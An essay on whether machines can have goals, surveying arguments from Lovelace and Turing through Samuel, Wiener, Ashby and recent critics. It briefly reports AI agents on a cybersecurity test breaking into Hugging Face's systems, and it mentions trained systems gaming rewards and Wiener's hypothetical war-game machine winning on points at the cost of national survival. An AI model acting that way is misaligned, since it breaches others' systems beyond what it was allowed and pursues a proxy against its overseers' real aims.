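# Can machines want? Goal-directedness in machines and the case against it

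## What the claim says and what a goal is

Philosophers of mind have long asked whether a machine can want anything, and the spread of AI systems has made the question practical. Many warnings about advanced AI assume that these systems will pursue goals. A common reply is that machines have no goals, either because computers only do what they are told or because people read human traits into software.

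The mathematician and Fields medalist Timothy Gowers has changed his mind about whether AI has wants. In January 2025 he recorded a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Gowers recalls in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that his main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and that it was doubtful AI had any. He now classes this as a "layer-1" argument, one that occurs to people when they first consider the subject and has a well-known answer. By October 2026 he put the probability that AI has wants at "basically 100%".

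The figure makes sense only together with the reasoning around it, which Kolen Cheung, in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, restates as a product of three probabilities:

P(doom) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(A | K, W)

Here W stands for AI having wants of any kind, K for its wanting everyone dead, and A for its having the power to kill everyone. The vertical bar means "given". If P(W) is zero, the product is zero and the other two factors don't matter, which made the old argument so attractive. If P(W) is close to one, the product may still be small, depending on the other two factors. Gowers says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the product's size.

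Gowers uses "want" to mean "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims", where the aims come from the system's training. He expressly excludes felt urges. Cheung compares this to the way people say that the cat wants in when they see it scratching at the door, without stopping to ask what it feels. As evidence, Gowers points to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI had set to work on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. How well the incident supports his claim depends heavily on his definition, because someone who insists that wants must involve feeling could accept every fact about the incident and still put P(W) near zero.

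The claim also depends heavily on the word "reasonable". A river gets around most obstacles and reaches the sea, so some people might find it reasonable to speak of its aims. On a stricter notion, a goal is an outcome that a system tends to bring about across changed circumstances because it adjusts its behaviour. A river has no goal in this sense because it doesn't adjust. Its water runs downhill at each point, and if the slope leads into a basin, the water stays there.

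### The machines in question

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. In ordinary software, people write the instructions for the task itself. For example, a payroll program applies the tax rules because a programmer typed them in.

A neural network is a program too, but the part that people write is short and general. Each layer takes in numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. The network's behavior depends on its weights. A large network has billions of them or more, and nobody sets them by hand.

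Training sets the network's weights. An automatic procedure runs the network, measures how good the output was, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. It repeats this an enormous number of times. When the measure is a score for how well the network's actions turned out, engineers call it a reward, and the procedure strengthens behaviour that led to a high reward.

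A language model is a neural network that engineers first train to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to what came before. Developers then train it further, partly with rewards, to answer questions and finish tasks.

"Agent" has several meanings. Its dictionary sense, as Cheung points out, is broad enough to include a cleaning agent. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents, a definition that doesn't require an inner life. Philosophers often require more, and Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium held that May, describes a "genuine tension" between the computing use of the word and others. The term "language model agent" is more definite. It means a language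 model run in a loop with tools. To repair a faulty program, for example, the model writes a command, other software executes it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write its next command. This repeats until the model stops or someone stops it.

### The claim as an argument

People usually state the case against machine wants in a sentence or two. Laid out in full, it runs like this:

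1. To want something, a thing must have feature X.
2. Machines lack X.
3. So machines cannot want anything.
4. Warnings about dangerous AI need AI systems that want things.
5. So those warnings conflict with what we know about machines.

The argument is weak in two places. Premises 1 and 2 show only that machines *do* not want, so concluding that they cannot requires the further claim that no machine could ever come to have X. The step to 5 also works only if "want" means the same in premise 4 as in premise 1.

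X also changes from speaker to speaker. For the investor Marc Andreessen it is life. Fortune (2023) quotes his manifesto, which says AI has no goals "because it's not alive" and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This mostly names what machines lack, without explaining why goals would require it. *Why LLMs are Not Sentient* (2026), by the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, offers an explanation based on the fact that an organism has to keep rebuilding itself. It must find energy, repair damage and fend off threats, or it dies. Some states are therefore good for the organism and others bad, and feelings developed as its way of telling them apart. Heylighen argues that language models don't maintain themselves, so nothing is good or bad for them, and concludes that worries about an AI rebellion are misplaced.

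Other critics treat wanting as a matter of feeling. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, traces the fear of an AI uprising to our habit of attributing human emotions and drives to machines. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, writes in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AIs do not feel or suffer, have no "innate preferences or underlying motivations", and lack the drive of living things to survive and stay stable.

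Other writers focus on where a goal comes from. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), describes a computer as a device that only follows instructions, and he treats apparent goal-seeking in AI as "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency". The philosopher Tom Cochrane, in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026), grants that AI agents come up with unexpected sub-goals, but he holds that these mean nothing apart from the aims that people set, just as running past a defender means nothing apart from trying to score.

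The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives the most careful version of the claim in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (2026). He accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes. But he holds that these purposes are imposed from outside, even when a system starts to pursue goals its makers did not intend. In his view, only living things currently have purposes of their own. He does not think this is because they are made of living matter, and he thinks AI systems could begin to develop purposes of their own in the same way.

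These critics agree on something like line 3 but on little else. A bacterium passes Andreessen's test but fails Cashmore's. A machine that developed purposes in the way Shea has in mind would satisfy Shea but not Andreessen. Because the critics apply different tests, their verdicts don't reinforce one another as they would if each had checked the same fact. They also disagree about the danger. Heylighen infers from the missing feature that the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is much less severe for present AI than many assume. Suleyman accepts something close to line 3 but not line 5. He finds nearly the same feature missing, yet he still describes controlling a system more capable than humanity as a greater challenge than any we have faced.

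Fortnow and Gowers may not disagree about the machines themselves. Both trace the goal-directed behaviour to training, from which Fortnow concludes that it isn't real agency and Gowers concludes that the system has wants. They disagree about whether a goal's origin matters, and that depends on the question. The origin may matter a great deal to whether a machine deserves moral concern or who answers for what it does, and Shea presents his contrast as one that bears on AI ethics and welfare. The origin matters much less for predicting what the machine will do next. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge did not choose that goal, but he will still try to stop people from crossing.

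### Three senses of "want"

According to Cheung, "want" first meant to lack, then to need (a motor can want a tune-up), and only in the eighteenth century to desire. For the dispute about machines, we need to divide the meanings differently, by what must be true of a thing for it to want something.

A system has a behavioural want when an observer can best predict its outward behaviour by supposing that it is after something. This definition is close to Gowers's and draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called predicting a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it the "intentional stance". Behavioural wants come in degrees. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that long plans require persistence, because a system that switches targets at each obstacle will not reliably reach its original one. Anything that carries out long plans must therefore act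 to some extent as though it wants things.

A functional want is an internal state that selects actions by whether they lead to an outcome. Whether a system has one depends on its internal workings rather than how it looks from outside, so someone could establish a functional want by examining those workings. In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea describes systems as more agentive when they have better mechanisms for representing goals and calculating how to achieve them, and also when their behaviour has a unity of purpose.

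A felt want is a desire that is consciously experienced: there is something it is like to have it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in an interview with the World Economic Forum, calls a thermostat an agent. It measures the temperature and has two rules, one for switching the heater on and one for switching it off, and Russell sees no sharp line between it and extremely complex agents like humans. Cochrane, by contrast, holds that a thermostat regulates the temperature without having the goal of regulating it. By the definition given above it does have a goal, though a very thin one, since it runs the heater longer when someone opens a window. This hardly counts as a behavioural want, because the two rules predict everything the thermostat does, and supposing that it is "after" warmth adds nothing. The functional want is borderline, because the setting does select actions, but by rule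 and not by whether they work. If an electrician wires the "too cold" switch to a cooler by mistake, the room gets colder and the thermostat keeps the cooler running, because nothing in it can register that the action is making things worse. There is no reason to suspect that a thermostat has a felt want.

A classic chess program is a clearer case. It lists its legal moves, works out the replies, scores the positions that could result and plays the move with the best outlook. An opponent who tried to predict it by calculating each step of its code would run out of time on the first move. Assuming that it is trying to win works far better, even when the opponent changes plan. So it has a behavioural want. It also has a functional want, because it uses the scores to choose moves by where they lead. Whether it feels anything when it loses its queen is a separate question, and neither its play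 nor its code gives any sign that it does.

This sense of "want" is narrow, though. O'Reilly's *AI's desire* contains a thought experiment in which AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, is connected to a smart speaker and asks passers-by whether they would like a game. In the functional sense, the program does not want to play, or not yet. It selects moves because they lead to winning, but the invitation is a fixed output that someone added. If it tried other wording after a refusal, or moved on to people more likely to accept, because doing so led to more games, it would want to play in this sense.

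Nearly everyone believes that the hungry dog has all three. It whines at the cupboard, tries the bin and follows whoever is carrying the plate, and we could predict all of this from "it wants food". Hunger is also a state inside the dog that changes which actions it takes, so the dog ignores the cupboard after a meal but takes an interest in it before one. Some of this may be habit rather than selection by outcome, and an experimenter would have to check, for instance by leaving the cupboard empty and seeing how soon the dog gives up. We infer the felt part from our own hunger and from the likeness between the dog's nervous system and ours.

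Some hold that desire starts from feelings, such as the way hunger feels, and that computers therefore can't have it. Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018) presents a dilemma for this view. If the feeling helps to cause behaviour, it is part of the natural order of causes, and a machine could in principle have it too. If it causes nothing, it is hard to see how it could be the root of what anyone does. A defender can accept that the feeling causes behaviour but say that the causes involved occur only in living bodies, which is roughly Suleyman and Heylighen's position. That is an empirical claim and needs its own evidence.

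Dogs and people want things in all three senses, so one word has served for all of them. A machine can want something in one sense but not in another. Premise 1 is most plausible when "want" means a felt want and X is feeling, since a felt want without feeling is a contradiction. Premise 4 is most plausible when "want" means a behavioural or functional want, since a chess program does not need to enjoy winning in order to win.

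### Grading the claims

Claims about machine goals differ widely in how well they are supported, and they can be sorted into three grades. A claim is *demonstrated* if experiments on existing systems have shown it and tested rival explanations. It is *mechanism-backed* if nobody has shown the effect it describes, but a known process would produce that effect and researchers have observed the process in part or in simpler systems. It is *speculative* if it rests on argument or analogy, without an observed mechanism.

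An experimenter can test the claim that a chess program picks its moves because they lead to a win against the rival explanation that it replays moves from a library of stored games. The first test is to set up a position that no game has ever reached, and the second is to reverse the scoring so that losing positions count as good. If the program plays well in the first test and starts playing to lose in the second, the results rule out the library explanation and demonstrate the claim. The second test is harder with a neural network, because no line of code holds the score and no one can simply read a goal off the weights. Experimenters have to rely on the network's behaviour in changed circumstances and on partial methods for examining its internals.

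Suppose someone claims that an AI agent running a business for ten years would hold to its objective through every setback. The claim is mechanism-backed, because training that strengthens whatever gets tasks finished is a known process that would push in that direction, and agents that hold to an objective through setbacks for a day would be part of the evidence. To raise the claim to demonstrated, someone would have to observe an agent over the full ten years and rule out more ordinary explanations, such as that the operators kept reminding it of its objective. A claim can also lose its grade. If an apparent goal disappears when an experimenter rewords an irrelevant sentence in the instructions, the goal was probably never there.

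The claim "This agent is frustrated when its task fails" is speculative if it refers to a felt want. Better behavioural evidence will not help much, because a model that has learned from human writing can produce the words of frustration whether or not it feels frustrated. The claim would be better supported if we had an accepted account of the process that gives rise to feeling and observed that process in the machine.

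Denials that machines can want also differ in strength. The claim that no machine can have a felt want is about consciousness. Suleyman thinks consciousness is very likely biological, but he also writes that the science is not settled. The claim that no machine can have a functional want is much bolder than it sounds, because a single clear counterexample, such as the chess program, refutes it.

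## Whether computers only do what they are told

A chess program picks its moves by where they lead, but a programmer wrote it to do so. For many people this settles the matter, because any wanting must then be the programmer's. Fortnow's description of the computer as a device that only follows instructions belongs to this line of thought, which goes back to the 1840s. The argument has four lines:

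1. Everything a computer does follows from its program.
2. People write the program.
3. So a computer does only what people have told it to do.
4. So a computer has no goals of its own.

Lines 1 and 2 are nearly true of ordinary software. The first problem is in line 3, because "told" can mean at least four things, and lines 1 and 2 support only the weakest of them.

### Four readings of "told"

Behaviour is *determined* if, given the program, the input and any random numbers, nothing else could have happened. It is *instructed* if someone ordered that particular behaviour, *foreseen* if someone knew the machine would do it, and *intended* if someone wanted it done.

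A program can follow its instructions and still produce a result that the programmer didn't foresee or didn't intend. Suppose a programmer wants the millionth prime number and writes a procedure that finds primes. The output is 15,485,863. She intended to get the right answer, but she didn't foresee that number, and it appears nowhere in her program. Now suppose she types the wrong tax rate into a payroll program. The program underpays everyone, exactly as she instructed, but nobody foresaw or intended it.

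If "told" means only "determined", line 4 doesn't follow. A chess program's code determines every move it makes, yet the program still selects moves because they lead to winning. A passage reprinted in Creative Computing (1977) accepts line 1 but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. According to the passage, if a computer ever thinks or creates, it will do so because of its program, but that program will make its behaviour depend heavily on the task and on signs of progress towards the goal.

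The stronger readings would support the argument better. If people had instructed every action, they would have made every choice in advance, so the machine would have nothing to select and therefore no functional want. If they had foreseen every action, we could predict the machine by asking them, without needing to suppose that it was after something, so it would have no behavioural want. If they had intended every result, any aims that showed in its behaviour would be theirs. Line 4 therefore relies on all three readings, and any of them can be false even when the machine runs its program perfectly.

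### Lovelace and Turing

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer, but never completed it. In 1843, Ada Lovelace published her translation of an article about the machine, together with her own *Notes by the Translator*. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow analysis but not anticipate new truths, she added, and its purpose was to help us make available what we already know. Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* reproduces the passage.

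Lovelace did not deny that the engine could produce something new. Decoherency's *Ada Lovelace and first computer program* (2018) recounts that she thought it might compose elaborate music if someone could express the relations between pitches in a suitable form. The music would be new, but its source would be the people who worked out the rules. She was also writing about one machine, and her sentence about what we can order it to do doesn't contain the word "only".

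Alan Turing added the word "only" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he paraphrased Lovelace's remark as the claim that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. He treated the remark as an objection to the idea that machines could think. His first reply was that Lovelace's lack of evidence that such machines could learn did not show that they couldn't. He also argued that the Analytical Engine was universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed it could mimic any other digital computer, so if any digital computer could originate something, the Analytical Engine could too.

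Turing next answered the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said that machines often surprised him, largely because he worked out in a hurry what they would do and got it wrong. He blamed the objection on the assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it, a mistake he thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to make. The same assumption leads people to think that if a program determines what a machine will do, the programmer must foresee it. Turing also described a small program he had put on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one, though someone who had the program could have computed it.

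In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?* (2021), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix points out that Turing answered Lovelace's claim about originating by discussing surprise, and that the two overlap only occasionally. Her example is AlphaGo's "move 37", whose value no Go expert had anticipated and which made experts rethink the game. In *Computing machinery, surprises and originality*, Delacroix calls the move "generative" but not original. In her view, finding it required only operational autonomy, which a pupil who has mastered long division also has. Originality requires creative autonomy, the ability to interpret a shared set of expectations and challenge them while remaining intelligible to the people who hold them.

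Delacroix is right about surprise, which depends on what the observer knows. A die can surprise us without originating anything. But this does little to defend line 4, because on her reading Lovelace's objection is about creativity, and a system can have goals with much less than that. AlphaGo selected moves because they led to winning, whether or not any of them was original in Delacroix's demanding sense, and a person who plays chess all her life without questioning its conventions still wants to win.

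Turing's reply about learning holds up better. He proposed to write a program that simulated a child's mind rather than an adult's, and then educate it, partly through signals of reward and punishment. A reward would make the events that led up to it more likely to recur, and a punishment would make them less likely. He noted that these definitions don't presuppose any feelings in the machine. He had taught one such machine a few things, but considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. Because the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", he found it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

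Turing asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules already describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the complete rules stay fixed while learning changes lesser rules that hold only for a time. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because it stays in force while the laws passed under it come and go. So a learning machine can be fully determined even though nobody wrote the lesser rules that govern its behaviour at a given moment.

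### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Within ten years, checkers programs could learn to outplay their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines, cited them in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) to attack the popular belief that nothing comes out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People took the belief to mean that a machine must always remain under its makers' control, and they dismissed the dangers on that basis. Wiener granted that we might eventually come to understand any machine's behaviour, but he worried that a fast machine could finish its task long before we understood what it was doing.

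Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had described his checkers program in 1959. It looked at least three moves ahead, assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for it, and played the move with the best resulting score. The score was a weighted sum:

score = w₀p + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Here p is the advantage in pieces, each f is some other feature of the board, such as control of the centre, and each w is a weight. Samuel supplied 38 features besides the piece advantage. The program used 16 at a time, replacing those that proved least useful with others from the reserve.

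The program learned by comparing the score it had given its position on the previous move with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the program had undervalued the earlier position, so it raised the weights of the features that had counted in that position's favour and lowered the weights of those that had counted against it. One copy of the program learned this way while playing against a second copy, which took over the learner's weights when the learner did better.

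After eight or ten hours of machine time, Samuel's checkers program played better than he did. In one series of tests, many of the features started with the wrong sign, so the program counted good things as bad. It detected this after thirteen or fourteen games. It made 1,039 sets of adjustments in 42 games, but it never adjusted the sign of the piece advantage, which Samuel had fixed himself. He reported that reversing this sign makes the program play "give-away" checkers, in which it tries to lose its pieces, and that learning only makes it better at losing them. He called the sign one of the instructions that define the machine's task.

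Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In the abridged text in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will and that, malfunctions aside, it puts out nothing that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

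His program bears this out only in part. Its play was determined, since every weight followed from his rules and the games played. He had given it the rules of checkers, a method for looking ahead and the direction in which winning lay, but not the final weights, because he didn't know them. He also didn't foresee its moves well enough to beat it. Although he intended it to win, he didn't intend everything it did. During part of the tests, a programming error kept the second copy from adopting better weights, and the machine followed the faulty instructions just as it followed the others.

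Samuel and Wiener disagreed less about machines than their tone suggests. By allowing for subsidiary intentions, Samuel conceded that a machine may work out aims that nobody listed. Wiener urged people to check that "the purpose put into the machine" was the one they truly wanted, which assumes that the purpose comes from us. They disagreed mainly about danger. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, described Wiener's later worries as almost paranoid and said that events had shown them to be largely unjustified. He also noted that Wiener had been calm in 1952 partly because he expected computers to remain far simpler than brains, and that computers had since become much faster and more complex. Samuel's reassurance therefore rested on the record up to 1981, at a time when computers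 were changing quickly.

Samuel also wrote that anyone who disagrees with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and human actions are as mechanical as the machine's. Turing had already distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour. A *rule of conduct* is a precept that a person can consciously follow, such as stopping at a red light. A *law of behaviour* is a regularity of nature, such as the fact that a man will squeak if you pinch him. A program, in the sense that makes line 1 true, is much more like a law of behaviour. If human bodies obey physical laws, there are laws of behaviour for people too, and no one concludes from this that people only do what they were told. Samuel could reply that the human will stands outside physical causation, but his case would then depend on a claim about people, not about computers. Someone who thinks that human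 actions are both physically caused and willed can reject both of his options.

### What people write in a trained network

In his 1959 paper, Samuel set aside what he called the neural-net approach to machine learning, which starts with a randomly connected network and shapes its behaviour through reward and punishment. He thought that practical devices of this kind were a long way off, and that his own method, a highly organised program that learned only certain things, was much more efficient. Today's large AI systems use the neural-net approach.

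People still write much of such a system. They write the architecture, which fixes how many layers the network has and how they connect. They choose the data, although other people wrote most of a language model's data for their own purposes. They also write the training rule, the automatic procedure that scores outputs and adjusts the weights, but they do not write the weights themselves.

A trained network's weights are still determined by the architecture, the data, the training rule and some random numbers, so a defender of line 3 can say that people told the network what to do indirectly. But this reply relies on the weak reading again. Lovelace's phrase was "know how to order", and engineers train networks largely for tasks they don't know how to write orders for. If anyone knew which weights make a network answer questions about French history, they could set those weights directly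 instead of training the network.

The goal is also less visible than it was in Samuel's program, where a single sign set the direction of winning and Samuel could read and reverse it. When engineers train a network with rewards, the reward is part of the training program. The trained network contains only weights, and it pursues whatever the training happened to strengthen. This is how some systems come to earn high rewards in ways their designers never wanted.

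Don Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, compares the older picture of programming to a wind-up toy car. Inside the car, notches on the edge of a turning plastic disk move a lever, so whoever cuts the disk decides where the car goes. Berkich then imagines a car with an echo-locator that cuts notches in its own disk to get around obstacles. The car could also adjust the notches according to whether it was getting closer to its goal, or start with many disks, throw out those that got it stuck and copy the rest with changes. A disk might even make further disks. Berkich writes that programs that evolve by mutation and selection strictly speaking have no programmer. This goes a little far, since somebody chose the test that decides which programs survive, though that person may have no idea how the survivors work.

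With language models, "told" regains its literal sense, because people give them orders in ordinary sentences. Turing expected something like this. He thought rewards and punishments could teach a machine to obey orders in some language, and that it would then need far fewer rewards and punishments. A language model has to be trained to obey, and the effect of an order, like that of any other input, depends on the model's weights. Some agents have no stated goal and must find out for themselves what counts as success.

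### Derived goals

The remaining part of the argument concerns where goals come from. In Berkich's statement of it, a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even if its behaviour sometimes surprises the designer. The claim is modelled on a familiar one about meaning. On this view, ink on a page has derived meaning because it means something only when people use it to, whereas a person's thoughts have meaning originally. Likewise, a machine would aim at things only because someone else already aimed at them.

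Berkich examines a 1981 argument for this view by the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker. Baker argued that to act, an entity must form intentions, and that forming an intention means thinking "I shall do A" and endorsing the thought. This requires a first-person perspective, which no amount of third-person information can supply. Oedipus, for example, could order a search for the killer of Laius without realising that he was the killer. Since machines have only information that they process by rules, Baker concluded that a computer could never have a will of its own.

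Berkich replies that this asks too much even of people. In his example, a caveman called Thog, with a sabre-toothed tiger behind him, doesn't stop to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree" before he climbs. Berkich prefers the philosopher Donald Davidson's account, on which someone acts with an intention when they favour some result and believe the action will bring it about, and this attitude and belief together cause the action in the right way. This may require a system to represent itself, but not to be self-conscious, and Berkich accepts that nobody knows how to program self-consciousness. He points to the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which received their destinations from mission control but mapped the ground and compared possible routes themselves. He calls this intention-formation "of the crudest sort".

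The rovers are a good reply to Baker, but they don't refute the claim that machines' goals are derived, because mission control chose the destinations. Elena Popa's *Human Goals Are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) defends this more modest claim. Popa accepts that AI systems can be autonomous in the sense of identifying or pursuing goals. But she argues that they depend on human agents, because they rely on human goals and values built into their design, and she concludes that they cannot be morally responsible.

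But human desires also have an outside source. Nobody chose to feel hunger, or to care about their children or what their neighbours think. Evolution and upbringing produced these desires. Turing compared evolution with the development of his child machine, matching the machine's structure with hereditary material and the experimenter's judgment with natural selection. If an outside source is enough to make a goal derived, people have few original goals or none.

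A defender can answer that evolution is not an agent and had no goals from which ours could be derived, whereas a machine has designers who wanted things. This is a real difference, but a sheepdog's drive to herd also came partly from human purposes, since people bred it to get sheep into pens. The drive still belongs to the dog, and a collie with no sheep may try to herd children. The dog may differ from the machine because it is alive and things can go well or badly for it, which is close to what Heylighen says. But then the machine's missing feature is life or welfare, and it no longer matters that someone else supplied the goal.

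Another defence is that people can revise what they were given. Delacroix observes that although a contingent history may have made us value something, we can still set out to change our attitudes. Many writers on AI risk think that a machine could not rationally do the same with its final goal, because giving up a goal is a poor way to achieve it. Wolfhart Totschnig disputes this in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He distinguishes the engineer's sense of autonomy, operating without supervision, from the philosopher's, choosing one's own goal. He argues that the usual view rests on doubtful assumptions about goals and values, and that a general AI might well change its final goal as its understanding of the world developed. For example, an agent whose final goal is to please the gods might come to believe that there are none. It could not simply carry on as before, and its old goal would not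 determine what should replace it.

Totschnig's conclusion is speculative, because he argues about a kind of machine that he does not show in operation. Even if he is right, the machine would revise its goals by methods that came from its training. But people also revise their values using other values, many of which they got from parents and teachers. People may well have a capacity for revision that machines so far lack, or have less of, but this capacity is a matter of degree and does not divide goals neatly into original and derived.

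The origin of a goal still matters for responsibility. A company that chose a system's objective, data and setting cannot excuse the harm it causes by saying that the machine decided. Makers can't excuse it by saying they couldn't foresee what happened, either, because someone who releases a machine knowing that she can't predict it has chosen to run that risk. Popa also concludes that the system itself cannot be responsible. That doesn't follow just from its goals having come from someone else, since a soldier ordered to hold a bridge is still responsible for what he does there. The conclusion also needs an account of what moral agency requires and why machines lack it.

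How a machine will behave is a separate question from where its goals come from. In a 2019 *New York Times* piece reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2019), Stuart Russell wrote that machines "have no objectives of their own" and that we give them objectives. He accepts the derived-goals claim, yet he is among the best-known people warning about advanced AI. As Wladawsky-Berger (2022) reports, Russell thinks a catastrophe could come from a very competent machine and people who can't specify completely and correctly what they want, without any emergent consciousness that comes up with its own aims.

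Wiener gave an example of this in 1960. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Since nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, its makers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points at the cost of national survival. Its goal would be derived from its makers' goals, and they would have written the rules of the game.

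## Feedback and the machine that holds to a target

When Wiener wrote about "the purpose put into the machine" in 1960, he was building on an account of machine purpose he had helped develop seventeen years earlier. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow argued that a single analysis of purpose fits both living things and some machines. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's war work on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

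Scientists at the time distrusted talk of purpose because it seemed to put causes in the future. If we say that a torpedo turned left in order to hit a ship, we seem to explain the turn by the hit, which came later. The explanation is even more puzzling when the torpedo misses, because it turns in much the same way but there is no hit to explain the turn. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought this problem was the main reason teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had been discredited. In their view, scientists were right to reject future causes but had also discarded the useful idea of purpose.

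They first defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that an observer may interpret as directed to a goal, and admitted that this was vague. Their examples are more helpful. A clock serves its owner's purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final state. A gun also serves a purpose, but it fires just as well at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because pursuing a target is part of how it works. At each moment the "error", the difference between its present state and the final state, controls what it does. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the returning signal reduces the error. Positive feedback increases a disturbance, as when a microphone stands too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

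The error exists in the present, so explaining the torpedo's turns doesn't require a future cause. The ship sounds louder on the left, so the rudder turns left. Each turn has the same kind of cause whether the torpedo hits or misses. *The Engineering of Purpose* describes this as present causes with present effects, except that the causation runs in a circle. The rudder changes the torpedo's heading, the heading changes the sound it receives, and the sound moves the rudder. Engineers had used such circles for more than two thousand years before anyone had a general theory of them. In the third century BC, Ktesibios of Alexandria kept the water in his clock at a constant level with a mechanism much like the float valve in a toilet tank.

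Rosenblueth and colleagues added that teleology in their sense doesn't conflict with determinism, which fits the case of the chess program.

### Two heaters

Imagine a heater that measures the temperature of a room at regular intervals and closes half of the gap to 20 degrees each time. If T is the present temperature, then

next temperature = T + ½ × (20 − T)

Suppose a heater closes half the gap to 20 degrees at each step. A room at 15 degrees goes to 17.5, then 18.75, then 19.375. Now someone opens a window for a while and the room drops to 12. The heater has no instruction about windows. The gap is now 8 degrees, so the heater adds 4 and the room reaches 16. The next step adds 2, and the room reaches 18.

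A second heater runs on a clock and adds 5 degrees every morning, whatever the temperature. On an ordinary day, the room starts at 15 and reaches 20, and this heater does a better job than the first. If the room starts at 12, it reaches only 17, and nothing in the heater detects that the room is 3 degrees below the target.

The first heater shows *persistence* (it recovers after a disturbance) and *plasticity* (it reaches the same outcome from different starting points). The second heater shows neither. Its owner has the goal of a room at 20 degrees, and the heater helps only on days when the owner has guessed the starting temperature correctly.

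In the first heater, both properties come from the same rule. The rule depends only on the present gap, so a room that has fallen to 12 gets the same treatment as one that began there. Other systems have one property without the other. A gun crew that measures the distance and works out the angle can hit a target from many positions, which is plasticity, but the shell can't correct for a gust of wind on the way. A snake's strike at a frog is similar. It is probably too fast for the snake's nervous system to correct, so Rosenblueth and colleagues classed it as purposeful behaviour without feedback. But they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. The two statements are consistent only if the signals that aim the strike beforehand count as feedback.

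Feedback can also fail. Suppose a unit can cool as well as heat, and it corrects by two and a half times the gap instead of half. From 15 degrees it sends the room to 27.5, then to 8.75, and the swings keep growing. In general, a unit that corrects by *k* times the gap multiplies the gap by (1 − *k*) at each step, so the gap shrinks only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. He still wants the drink. A system may therefore have a target and miss it because its control is bad.

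### The homeostat

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine that, unlike a thermostat, could recover from crossed wiring. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. Each magnet's position controlled the currents its unit sent to the other three. Those currents moved the other magnets, which changed the currents again. With some electrical settings, all four magnets settled at the centre and returned there after a push, but with others they swung away faster and faster.

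Ashby then added a second loop. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a switch stepped through new settings until the magnet came back. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations. Ashby took the values for the settings from a published table of random numbers.

In one run he used a single unit and reversed a connection, so that the unit pushed its magnet away from the centre. The magnet ran off, the switch moved one place, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth worked. In another run he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he thought of only after building the machine. The homeostat found settings that kept the magnets steady with the fibre in place. When he lifted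 the fibre off, the magnets became unstable, because the settings had come to depend on it.

The random numbers and the late idea of the fibre mean that Ashby could not have stored the right response to each disturbance in advance. The homeostat therefore shows that a machine can hold to a target by changing its own connections when they fail. Ashby compared it with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level by moving the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that make the plane roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the automatic pilot will increase every roll and never correct the mistake. A homeostat in its place would make the same mistake at first, but would then change its settings until the plane levelled out.

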